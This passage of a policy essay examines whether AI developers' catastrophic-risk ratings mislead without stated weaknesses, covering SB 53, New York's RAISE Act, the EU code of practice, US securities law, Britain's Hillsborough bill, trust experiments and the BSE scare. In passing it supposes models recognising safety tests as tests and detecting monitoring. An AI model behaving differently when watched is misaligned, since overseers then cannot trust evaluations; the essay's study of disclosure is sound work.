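Developers could argue that if the risk from a model really is negligible, it isn't "material", so a statement calling it negligible isn't about "catastrophic risk" as the act defines it. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt the statements most likely to reassure people wrongly. The computing threshold is a more serious gap, because the ban doesn't cover dangerous models trained with less computing power. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model falls below the threshold.

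The ban doesn't cover a statement that was made in good faith and was "reasonable under the circumstances". According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers added this exception by amendment and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can put the summary inside a longer document, such as the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. They don't have to give their assumptions, the limits of their tests or the record of their earlier assessments. A developer could comply by reporting a risk as "very low" deep in a long document, without explaining why the rating might be wrong.

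The public gets even less information about models that a company uses internally. Large developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for this use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, but the summaries are confidential. The same set of amendments removed a requirement to publish them. METR's assessment of four companies covered this kind of use.

### Is an unexplained "very low" misleading?

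Suppose a developer announces that the risk of catastrophe from its new frontier model is "very low". The developer's main evidence is a staff survey as coarse as the one METR criticised, and the announcement doesn't mention the survey.

California's attorney general would find it very hard to prove the statement false, because nobody can measure the risk. The attorney general would have to argue that the statement is misleading because readers will assume that a developer's formal rating rests on more than a poll of its employees. The developer would reply that the statement was its sincere opinion. SB 53 contains no special rule for opinions or omissions, so a court would probably look to other areas of law.

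The omission must also be material. In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A court that applied this test to a member of the public instead of an investor would probably find the survey material if it was the main evidence for the rating, but might not if it was one of ten pieces of evidence.

The good-faith exception then makes the answer depend on what the developer knew and did:

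- If capability tests and an outside review pointed the same way as the survey, the statement was probably reasonable, and the exception protects it.
- If the staff sincerely believed the rating but had no other evidence, and nobody had checked whether the survey could support it, they acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. The exception requires both.
- If an employee had warned that the survey couldn't support "very low" and the company ignored the warning, even its good faith is doubtful.

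The statement could well be unlawful if the survey was nearly all the evidence the developer had. The developer could remove most of the legal risk by adding one sentence: "This rating rests mainly on a survey of 20 of our staff, and we have not tested how accurate such surveys are." SB 53 doesn't require that sentence, but it gives the developer a reason to include it.

The attorney general would seldom learn about an ignored warning from published documents. SB 53 therefore protects certain employees who report a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who have the power to investigate. Those provisions don't protect an employee who takes the same concern to a newspaper. Members of the public can't sue under the ban, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual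 revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year.

A commenter on LessWrong's *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the ban gives companies "an incentive" to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A large developer can't stay completely silent, because it has to publish the summary. But it can keep its executives from discussing the subject in interviews and replace a specific admission with a general warning that its lawyers consider safe. The good-faith exception reduces this danger, since somebody who says "I'd guess 10%, and nobody has a good model" is being candid about the basis of the guess. Posts that employees write in their own name, such as Hubinger's, may not count as statements by the developer.

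### New York copies most of it

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version closely tracks California's act in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

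New York's ban on misleading statements is much the same as California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as covering statements about catastrophic risk and a developer's management of it. The basic transparency report also has the same contents as California's: a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. These do not include how likely the model is to cause a disaster. Large developers have to provide more, as they do in California.

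One difference is that New York's act gives rulemaking authority to a new state office, according to Pozza and colleagues. If that authority covers the contents of risk summaries, the state could ask developers for their main reasons for doubt without passing another law.

### Europe asks about uncertainty, in private

The European Union's rules address the quality of risk estimates in the most depth. The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, large-scale harm across the EU) to assess and reduce that risk. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can also demonstrate compliance by other means. The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

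The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimates can be numbers or words such as "moderate". Before accepting a risk, signatories must add a safety margin that accounts for uncertainty in the assessment. One of the code's examples of such uncertainty is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is close to calibration.

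Suppose a developer will accept a 3% chance that a model can get past a particular safeguard, and it estimates the chance at 2%. Without a margin, it can go ahead. But if its earlier estimates of similar risks turned out to be half the true figure, a margin based on that record would raise 2% to 4%, and the developer would need better safeguards first. There is no such record for an event that has never happened, and the code doesn't set the size of the margin in that case, so two companies with the same evidence could choose very different margins.

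Signatories have to explain their reasoning in a Model Report, including the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would stop holding. This comes close to a duty to state weaknesses. But the report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the office must receive it before the model goes on the market. Signatories have to publish a summary only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but it doesn't have to include the margin.

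There are good reasons to keep part of a Model Report secret. Details of a failed safeguard could help somebody attack the model, and the AI Office can ask follow-up questions that a newspaper reader can't. Neither reason justifies hiding that a survey was too small or that similar assessments have been wrong before. These facts rarely help an attacker, though they may embarrass the company.

The AI Act's penalties are also larger than California's. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The same limit applies when a company answers the Commission's requests with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can therefore fine a company for leaving something out of its answers,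 but this rule doesn't protect a citizen who reads an incomplete summary.

### When an honest opinion misleads investors

The clearest answer to a developer who defends "very low" as a sincere opinion comes from American securities law, in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015).

Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. It said this in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The federal government later accused Omnicare of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. A lower court thought it was enough for the funds to allege that the company's belief was wrong.

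The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the court, said that an honest opinion can still mislead by what it leaves out. Investors will assume that a company which calls its conduct lawful has seriously looked into the question. If it never consulted a lawyer and doesn't tell them, the statement may mislead them even though the company believes it.

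The court also limited what companies must disclose. If six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company needn't mention the junior lawyer, because reasonable investors know that opinions often rest on a weighing of competing facts. Investors who sue have to identify particular facts the company omitted about its inquiry or knowledge, and show that these conflict with what a reasonable reader would take from the opinion in its context, including any caveats.

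A developer that tells investors "We believe the catastrophic risk from our models is very low" after polling 20 employees and doing little else is much like a company that never consulted a lawyer. If it ran extensive tests but didn't mention one reviewer's disagreement, it is closer to the company whose junior lawyer had doubts. The hard cases are in between, such as a developer that ran many tests but knows its models can recognise most of them as tests.

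*Omnicare* also supports the idea that an expert's rating implies a method, at least in formal documents. Kagan wrote that investors don't expect such filings to contain "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments" of the sort people offer in daily life. By the same reasoning, a risk report implies a method more strongly than a social media post does. But the decision concerns investors, and a court would have to choose to apply it to the general public.

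### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a proposed share offering. It completed the offering in November, according to the Associated Press. Companies have to describe the main risks of an investment in a "risk factors" section, and federal rules discourage generic ones. Before the offering, journalists at Semafor wondered how the lawyers would handle human extinction and drafted a parody in *How do you price the end of the world?* It opens with a warning that the company can't promise its products won't destroy civilisation.

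The parody is funny partly because such a warning would protect a company so well. Anthropic's warning about existential risks, as The Straits Times reported it, is also hard to attack under *Omnicare*, because it contains no reassuring claim that an omitted fact could undermine.

A warning can still mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, over warnings that security problems could damage its business. When it gave those warnings, Alphabet had already found such a problem in its social network Google+ and had not told investors. If a developer has caught its models detecting monitoring, it should therefore tell investors how often, not just warn that the models "may" do so. Investors could then judge much better how far to trust the company's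 tests.

Investors also have some protection when a listed company makes claims outside a prospectus, such as in a risk report on its website. The main federal anti-fraud rule covers misleading statements connected with share trading, but investors must show that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this rule prohibits half-truths but not pure silence. A company that publishes a risk estimate of "low" may therefore have to explain it, but would not violate the rule by publishing nothing.

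These laws compensate people for losing money on shares. An investor who bought 100 shares at an offering price of $80 and sold them at $60 before suing over a misleading registration statement could recover up to $2,000, minus any part of the loss that the company proves had other causes. Someone who relied on the same statement when deciding how to vote, but never bought a share, could recover nothing. But anyone can read a public prospectus, so the public also benefits when investors' lawyers force a company to be more specific.

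### Candour from British officials

Britain is close to imposing a duty of candour on officials through the Public Office (Accountability) Bill. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 football stadium crush that killed 97 people and that the police blamed on the fans. The House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected it to become law within weeks, but it was still before Parliament in late November. UK Parliament's status page, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, updated on 26 November, listed a House of Lords version of 21 October as the current text.

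The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version of the bill that left the Commons in July. Burnham, who passed on the AI Security Institute's warning as prime minister, introduced an earlier version as a backbencher. Whether the July version would make officials disclose the weaknesses of a risk assessment depends on which part of the bill applies.

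The strongest duty applies to inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. Officials must tell an investigation that they hold relevant information. Once it directs them to help, they must also point out whatever is likely to be especially significant and correct errors and omissions. An official who had described a risk as "low" on weak evidence would have to disclose that the evidence was weak. Deliberately obstructing the investigation could bring up to two years in prison. But such investigations generally begin after people have died or something has gone badly wrong, so this part of the bill would not help anyone decide whether to accept the risk.

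The duty could also apply to AI companies, because it covers private firms that had health and safety responsibilities in connection with an incident, or that supplied a public authority with a service that significantly affected the public. The ministry's example is a company whose faulty software caused something like the Post Office scandal, in which prosecutors relied on a defective accounting system to convict innocent people. If a government department used an AI model to run a public service and the model caused a disaster, the model's developer might have to hand over its internal risk assessments.

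A separate offence of misleading the public applies even when there is no inquiry. The official must intend to mislead people or be reckless about it, and must know, or ought to know, that the act is seriously improper. An act is seriously improper only if it involves significant or repeated dishonesty about a matter of significant public concern, causes or could cause harm, and departs seriously from proper conduct. A reasonable person would also have to consider it seriously improper.

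If a department announced that AI risks were "under control" while it held a letter like the AI Security Institute's on the limits of safety techniques, officials who concealed the letter to avoid criticism might commit the offence. A minister who simply left "highly uncertain" out of a speech almost certainly wouldn't. The notes distinguish a minister's unprepared remarks in an interview from a formal statement released through a department. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, includes a Lords debate in February about why the offence excludes MPs and peers.

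The bill's requirement for codes of ethics might do more for disclosure than any other part of it. Every public authority would need a published code that expects its staff to act with candour in their work. Each authority would decide what candour means for its own functions and what happens to people who break the code. A department that publishes AI risk assessments could require its staff to explain the main limitations of each one, much as actuaries' standards do, though the bill wouldn't force it to.

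### Who the duties protect

| Rule | Bans misleading statements | Requires a published assessment | Requires weaknesses to be stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California) | To anyone | Summary, from large developers | No |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | To anyone | Summary, from large developers | No |
| AI Act and code (EU) | To the regulator | Summary, where necessary | To the regulator |
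| Securities law (US) | To investors | No | To investors, if silence would make an opinion misleading |
| Accountability bill (UK, not yet law) | To the public, if dishonest and seriously improper | No | To inquiries |

Only the rules in California, New York and Britain directly protect the public against misleading statements, and in all three places officials decide whether to bring a case. Where the law requires someone to explain an estimate's weaknesses, the explanation goes to a regulator, an investor or an inquiry. The professional codes set a higher standard but have little power over AI developers.

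A developer that has signed the EU code already has to write down the conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk would fail. California could require it to include a short version of these conditions in the summary it publishes there, which would take little extra work. The developer is likely to object that the public would stop trusting its ratings.

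## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A developer that expects disclosing an estimate's weakness to reduce public trust is disputing premise 5, that disclosure does no more harm than keeping quiet. Psychologists have tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust on more than 25,000 people, mostly with statistics about unemployment and Covid, and the results depend on what the speaker admits. Putting a range around a number barely reduces trust. Saying that the evidence is poor reduces it more, at least for trust in the information itself. Hardly anyone has tested the admission that AI risk estimates most need, which is that the experts' method has a poor record or none.

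### Ranges and vague words

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text put the number of people out of work at 1,484,000. One group read only that figure, a second also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate, it could be somewhat higher or lower". Across the three topics, trust in the number averaged 4.52 out of 7 when the text didn't mention uncertainty. It averaged 4.31 with a range, a drop that could have been due to chance, and 3.51 with the vague sentence.

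*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) made the same comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Everyone read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught Covid needed hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another read a vague sentence like the British one.

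The table shows how much each addition changed trust, in standard deviations. The first row pools the four online experiments by van der Bles and her team.

| Experiments | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Vague sentence: trust in number | Vague sentence: trust in source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four in Britain, pooled | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| One in 12 countries | −0.11 | about −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

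An effect of −0.55 means that the average person who read the vague sentence trusted the number about as much as someone at the 29th percentile of those who hadn't read it. An effect of −0.15 puts the average person at the 44th percentile, and −0.03 at the 49th. The effects of giving a range on trust in the source are too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fifth British experiment, on 15 October 2019, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real news story about unemployment. Those who read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than readers who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. These readers had chosen to answer a survey, so they may not be typical.

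These results are encouraging for anyone who can honestly give a range, but AI companies mostly can't. A rating of "low" has no number to put a range around, so a company would have to invent the limits. The alternative is to express uncertainty in words, which reduces trust more. The AI Security Institute's phrase "highly uncertain" is much closer to the vague sentence than to the range. Adding the word "estimated" wouldn't solve this either, because van der Bles and colleagues found that it didn't make people think a number was any less certain.

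A range may also preserve trust partly because people learn so little from it. In the second British experiment, halving or doubling the range's width made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Kerr and colleagues ran another experiment on 2,309 people in Britain, some of whom read a forecast of 591 Covid deaths a day for the following week. Those who also saw the range, 371 to 1,081, rated the forecast no more uncertain than those who didn't. The range didn't lower trust, but it doesn't seem to have informed readers either. If people trust an unreliable number too much, an effective disclosure should lower their trust in it.

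### People who react in opposite ways

In the 1990s, the risk researchers Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic studied how Americans react when a government agency gives a range for an environmental health risk. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of such research, reports that most participants in their first study took the range as a sign of honesty. In a follow-up, as many people disagreed with that view as agreed. About a third thought that discussing a range made the government seem less competent, and about 40% didn't think it was telling the truth. Johnson later reanalysed this work with new data and found that 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

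An experiment can show that admitting uncertainty has no average effect on trust even when many people's trust has changed. Suppose that an admission of doubt makes 20% of listeners trust an agency one point more, and 10% trust it two points less. The average stays the same, but one listener in ten now trusts the agency much less and may ignore it in an emergency.

The latest review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the 28 found no effect, and the overall result held in the seven studies without major design flaws. This is strong evidence against the belief that admitting uncertainty generally reduces trust, but not against Johnson and Slovic's finding that it does so for some people.

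Prior beliefs may explain part of the split, although the British experiments found no evidence that they do. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, started from the hypothesis that admitting uncertainty lowers trust more when the evidence agrees with what people already believe. If this holds for AI, a researcher who calls "10%" a guess would lose more trust among listeners who were already afraid, and a company that calls "low" a guess would lose more among those who were already calm. In the British experiments, people who favoured immigration trusted migration statistics more than people who opposed it, but both groups reacted to stated uncertainty in the same way.

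### Admitting that the evidence is poor

Telling people that the evidence behind a number may not be sound is a more serious admission than giving a range, which describes how far the number might be off if the evidence is sound. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of this admission in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, using three experiments with 6,489 people in Britain. In the first, everyone read that an estimated 8 in every 100 people who tested positive for Covid would die. Some also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain, either because experts disagreed or because data were lacking. Both groups trusted the figure less than people who had read nothing about quality, and were less willing to base decisions on it. The effect was small, with the messages explaining only about 1.5% of the variation in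 trust.

The later experiments added a label for high-quality evidence, which made no significant difference compared with no label. But people treated evidence of unknown quality much like evidence they knew to be poor. Giving a reason for the label didn't help.

People who heard nothing about the evidence trusted the figure about as much as people who heard that the evidence was good. This supports premise 3, that a number from an expert implies a sound method unless the expert says otherwise. It also shows why a speaker gains by staying silent about the evidence. The experiments concerned a health statistic, so they don't prove that people read "10%" or "low" from an AI researcher in the same way, but they are the nearest thing to a direct test.

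Disclosure should lower trust in a poorly supported figure. More worryingly, it may also lower trust in whoever admits the weakness, though the evidence for this is mixed. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility, by 0.09 standard deviations. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment in which students trusted a cancer scientist more if the scientist mentioned a study's limitations. When researchers repeated it in shopping malls, the journalist gained credibility but the scientist didn't. In a German experiment, a scientist who called a Covid result "of limited significance" lost trust, although ratings of the scientist's competence and integrity didn't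 change.

Whether a speaker loses trust may depend on how much uncertainty they admit. *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (Howe, MacInnis and colleagues, 2019) found that people had more confidence in climate scientists who gave a best and a worst case for sea level rise, such as 1 foot and 4 feet. Trust fell when the scientists added that storms could make the effects even worse. People apparently accept uncertainty more readily when it has limits, and nobody can set those limits for catastrophic risk from AI.

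Disagreement between experts is also hard to admit without losing trust. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports that no study had found a positive effect from disclosing it. In one experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, people trusted scientists less after reading conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer. An honest account of AI risk probably can't avoid losing some trust, because it has to mention much wider disagreement. In the 2023 debate, the two groups' estimates started 250-fold apart.

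### "Our method has a poor record"

A third admission an AI developer could make is that earlier judgements of the same kind were wrong, or that nobody has ever been able to check them. This differs from admitting that the evidence is thin, because more data wouldn't fix the problem.

There is almost no direct evidence about how people react when told that the method behind an estimate has often been wrong, and none of the experiments above tested this. Gretton and Mastroianni sort uncertainty into gaps in knowledge, disagreement and margins of error, and a method's record doesn't fit neatly into any of them. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness*, an article on medical ethics, comes close because it concerns doubt about medical knowledge in general rather than about one treatment. However, it describes the research on trust as mixed and offers no test of its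 own.

Two experiments came close to testing whether admitting a poor record reduces trust. Kerr and colleagues mention one in which people read an estimate of the size of Britain's economy, and some were warned that statisticians would probably revise it. The warning didn't affect trust in the source, but a revision of a few tenths of a percentage point is routine and doesn't amount to a poor record. Gretton and Mastroianni describe another in which reminding people that official advice about Covid had changed made them think less of the experts. Telling them beforehand that advice changes as science progresses reduced this effect. If this applies to AI, admitting past errors does reduce credibility, but a speaker can limit the loss by explaining in advance why estimates will change.

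An AI developer that says candour would destroy the public's trust could test that claim properly and cheaply. Four groups could read the same rating of "low" from the developer. One would read nothing else, one would also see a range, one would learn that the evidence was thin, and one would learn that the developer had raised two of its last five ratings after finding that it had missed something. Reliably detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups takes about 16/d² people in each. For a difference of 0.2, that is 400 per group, or 1,600 in all. At about £2 each, the rate in Kerr's second experiment, participants would cost £3,200.

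### When the evidence changes

All of these experiments measured trust straight after the message, but an expert who sounds certain risks losing trust later if the claim turns out to be wrong. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). In one version, the representative said, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective." In the other, the representative put it at between 50% and 70% and explained that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. The two groups trusted the representative equally. They then imagined reading, a week later, that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

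Trust fell in both groups, but it fell further among people who had heard the confident announcement, who ended up 0.34 standard deviations below the others. Their willingness to get vaccinated also fell more. This happened even though the cautious announcement was wrong too, since the new figure was outside the range it had given. But the announcements differed in more than the range. The confident one promised that the vaccine would "significantly drive down" infections, while the cautious one said it would "hopefully" do so, so people may have been reacting more to the broken promise than to the missing range.

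In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested the effects of admitting uncertainty and of explaining it. They gave 800 people a made-up statement from a health authority that a new vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. The statement came with no mention of uncertainty, with uncertainty but no reason for it, or with uncertainty and one of two reasons. Participants then learned that new data did show a link. Those who had read about the uncertainty lost less trust in the authority than those who hadn't, and explaining it did no harm. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Charlotte Dries, who led the study, calls its set-up "very artificial" and agrees that it needs repeating with a more representative sample.

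Admitting uncertainty also seems to help software that gives advice keep people's trust. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people initially trusted a software agent equally whether or not it stated how uncertain its advice was. After the advice failed, they lost less trust in the agent that had stated its uncertainty.

Whether a developer gains trust by admitting doubt may depend on how likely its estimate is to need correcting. Suppose that admitting doubt in words lowers trust by 0.21 standard deviations if the estimate never needs correcting, as in the pooled British experiments, and leaves trust 0.34 higher than it would otherwise be if it does, as in Batteux's. Then the admission raises trust, on average, if the chance of a correction is more than 0.21/(0.21 + 0.34), or about 38%. If the developer can give a range that lowers trust by only 0.03, the threshold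 falls to about 8%. These percentages are only illustrative because the figures come from different experiments, but the comparison is the right one to make. A developer that expects to revise its ratings often has a self-interested reason to admit doubt.

In both vaccine experiments, the news was worse than the official had suggested. That is close to Anthropic's situation in August, when it changed its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" after incidents it had missed. The experiments are less relevant to a warning like Hubinger's, because neither tested an alarming estimate that turned out to be too high. People might react quite differently to an expert who frightened them for nothing.

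Silence about uncertainty also does harm that a laboratory experiment won't detect. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid vaccines. Of these, 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of the 265 (about one in five of everyone surveyed) felt that key information was missing, including information about uncertainties. People aren't always right about why they distrust something, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it comes from a real crisis. The British government's handling of BSE is a longer and better documented case.

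### Can openness destroy trust that experts deserve?

The philosopher Stephen John argued in a 2018 article that openness can lead people to trust scientists less than they should. Non-experts can't check the science itself, so they judge scientists partly by whether their conduct fits a picture of how good science works. Many people wrongly imagine that real scientists agree with each other, follow fixed rules and never rely on judgement. When they see the arguments and judgement calls of ordinary research, they conclude that the research is bad. John's example is the climate researchers' emails stolen from the University of East Anglia in 2009, which many readers took as proof of misconduct. If he is right, openness can do more harm than good until people have a better picture of how science works.

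Some of the evidence fits John's account of how this happens. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment in which people read climate projections given as ranges. They were more willing to change their behaviour if they had first read that science involves debate and uncertainty than if they had read that it seeks absolute truth. People's picture of science affected their response, but this suggests correcting the picture instead of hiding the uncertainty. Such correction doesn't always work. Participants in Spain trusted the health ministry less after reading an uncertain announcement about an imaginary flu outbreak, even when reminded that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of health risks.

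John's argument applies only to trust that experts deserve, so it is much weaker for AI catastrophe estimates than for climate science. Climate researchers can check their models against decades of measurements, but nobody can check a rating of "very low" or a forecast of "10%" for an AI catastrophe. People who trust these estimates less after learning this aren't making a mistake.

With AI, the main danger is that distrust spreads from uncertain risk estimates to well-supported findings. The AI Security Institute also tests what models can do today, and other people can repeat those tests. A voter who heard that nobody can estimate the chance of losing control of AI might then dismiss a solid finding that a model can break into company networks. The Institute would lose trust it deserved. It can reduce this danger by stating which of its findings are uncertain.

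The philosopher Onora O'Neill, as Dries explains to Undark, distinguishes trustworthiness, which is a property of the speaker, from trust, which the listener gives. Trust is valuable when people place it in someone trustworthy and harmful when they place it in someone who isn't. By this standard, a developer that loses trust by admitting its rating is a guess has harmed nobody if its listeners had trusted the rating too much.

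Most of the experiments measured whether trust rose or fell, which can't show whether people ended up trusting the right things. The few relevant results are mixed. People trusted figures less when they learned that the evidence was poor, as O'Neill would want. But their trust hardly depended on how uncertain the figures were, since they responded to narrow and wide ranges in much the same way. O'Neill also asks for "intelligent openness", which means that people can understand the information, use it and check it. Readers may not be able to use a bare range if they can't tell whether it is wide enough to matter.

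O'Neill's distinction only partly answers the developer's objection. A government that has always been candid may still need people to follow instructions in an emergency, and they may refuse for bad reasons. When Undark asked whether health officials should ever hold back uncertainties to achieve a better outcome, Dries called it "a question of values". But it isn't clear that a small loss of trust changes what people do. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science*, researchers deliberately changed how much 3,761 people trusted science, and found no effect on whether they intended to wear masks, keep their distance or get vaccinated. Batteux and colleagues, however, found that trust partly explained people's intention to get vaccinated.

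Premise 5 supports disclosing doubt only when the disclosure is accurate. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026) reports that a message framed around uncertainty raised doubt, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated and encouraged science denial. Exaggerating the doubt about well-tested vaccines misleads people as much as hiding real doubt does. An AI company could mislead people in the same way by insisting that catastrophic risk is unknowable whenever somebody proposes regulation.

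### How far the results transfer to AI

Most of these experiments used measurable facts. Statisticians can revise an unemployment figure next month, and the people who read about Covid deaths knew that the true number would emerge. The ranges were also modest. In the 12-country experiment, the top of the range was 3.4 times the bottom, while the middle half of AI experts' extinction estimates spans a factor of 48. A range that wide might seem like an admission of ignorance and reduce trust as much as the vague sentence did.

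The stakes in these studies were also small. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study emotional subjects, such as a person's own risk of cancer, where uncertainty might provoke strong reactions. Telling people that we don't know how likely AI is to kill their children is a different kind of message from giving a margin of error on unemployment.

The speakers also differed. A national statistics office doesn't sell unemployment figures, but an AI company sells the models whose risk it rates. In a study of acne treatment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, a local doctor could give a fairly narrow range for the risk of side effects without losing credibility, but a pharmaceutical company couldn't. If people see AI developers as more like drug companies than doctors, developers may lose more trust by admitting doubt than most of the experiments suggest. It might then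 be better for an outside body such as METR to explain the estimates' weaknesses.

Real developers speak to the public repeatedly. Anthropic, for example, issued at least five ratings in ten months. But according to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), 27 of the 28 experiments in the latest review used fictitious texts, and almost all measured trust immediately after people had read them. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on whether repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust. If each admission lowered trust by 0.21 standard deviations and the losses added up, five would move the average listener from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 15th. If people got used to hearing about doubt, only the first admission might lower their trust.

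## BSE: reassurance that left out the uncertainty

From 1989 to 1996, British ministers and chief medical officers repeatedly told the public that beef was safe to eat. They were relying on a risk estimate that came with a warning that it might be wrong. The public heard this reassurance for seven years and then learned that young people were dying, whereas the experiments on trust mostly measured how people reacted, within minutes, to a message about something invented.

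### "Remote", with a warning attached

BSE, or mad cow disease, is a fatal disease that leaves microscopic holes in a cow's brain. A government laboratory identified it in November 1986. It belongs to the same family as scrapie, which has killed sheep for about 250 years, and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (CJD), a very rare brain disease in humans. These diseases take years or decades to cause symptoms. In the London Review of Books in December 2000, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington explains the majority view that the infectious agent is a misshapen protein, which makes normal copies of the protein change shape.

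By the end of 1987 an epidemiologist at the agriculture ministry had concluded that cattle were catching BSE from feed containing the remains of other animals. In April 1988 the government set up a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to advise on the disease's implications. The working party reported in February 1989 that the risk of BSE passing to humans "appeared remote".

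Its reasoning depended on comparing BSE with scrapie. The first cattle to fall ill had probably eaten the remains of sheep with scrapie, so BSE looked like scrapie in a new animal. People had eaten infected sheep for at least 200 years, and detailed studies had found no link between scrapie and CJD. If BSE behaved like scrapie, eating beef should be just as harmless.

Southwood and his colleagues knew how little evidence supported this, and a careful reader of their work could see it too. They wrote that a "paucity of the available evidence" had limited their work, and that if they had judged the likelihoods wrongly, "the implications would be extremely serious". But nobody started one of the most important tests of the scrapie theory, feeding cows material from infected sheep, until 1997.

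Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula for arguments that may be wrong fits this case well. Suppose an adviser in 1989 thought the scrapie theory was 90% likely to be right. Suppose also that the chance of BSE infecting people was 0.1% if the theory was right and 20% if it was wrong (all three figures are invented). The overall chance is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, so anyone who passes on the conclusion without the warning leaves out most of the risk.

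The working party also included no specialists in this family of diseases, who were best placed to judge how likely the theory was to be wrong. Southwood later explained that the organisers wanted to avoid anyone involved in the controversy over the infectious agent. Pennington thinks the lack of specialists almost certainly left people exposed to BSE for longer than necessary.

### How the warning fell away

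In November 1989 the government banned the use in human food of the cattle offal most likely to carry the disease, such as brain and spinal cord. From then on, "beef is safe" meant that beef was safe if slaughterhouses removed all the dangerous parts. They didn't always do so, and the rules had gaps. The chronology in *The Politics of BSE* (Packer, 2006) shows that manufacturers could legally use meat stripped by machine from cattle backbones until 15 December 1995. The ban also couldn't help anyone who had eaten infected meat before it began.

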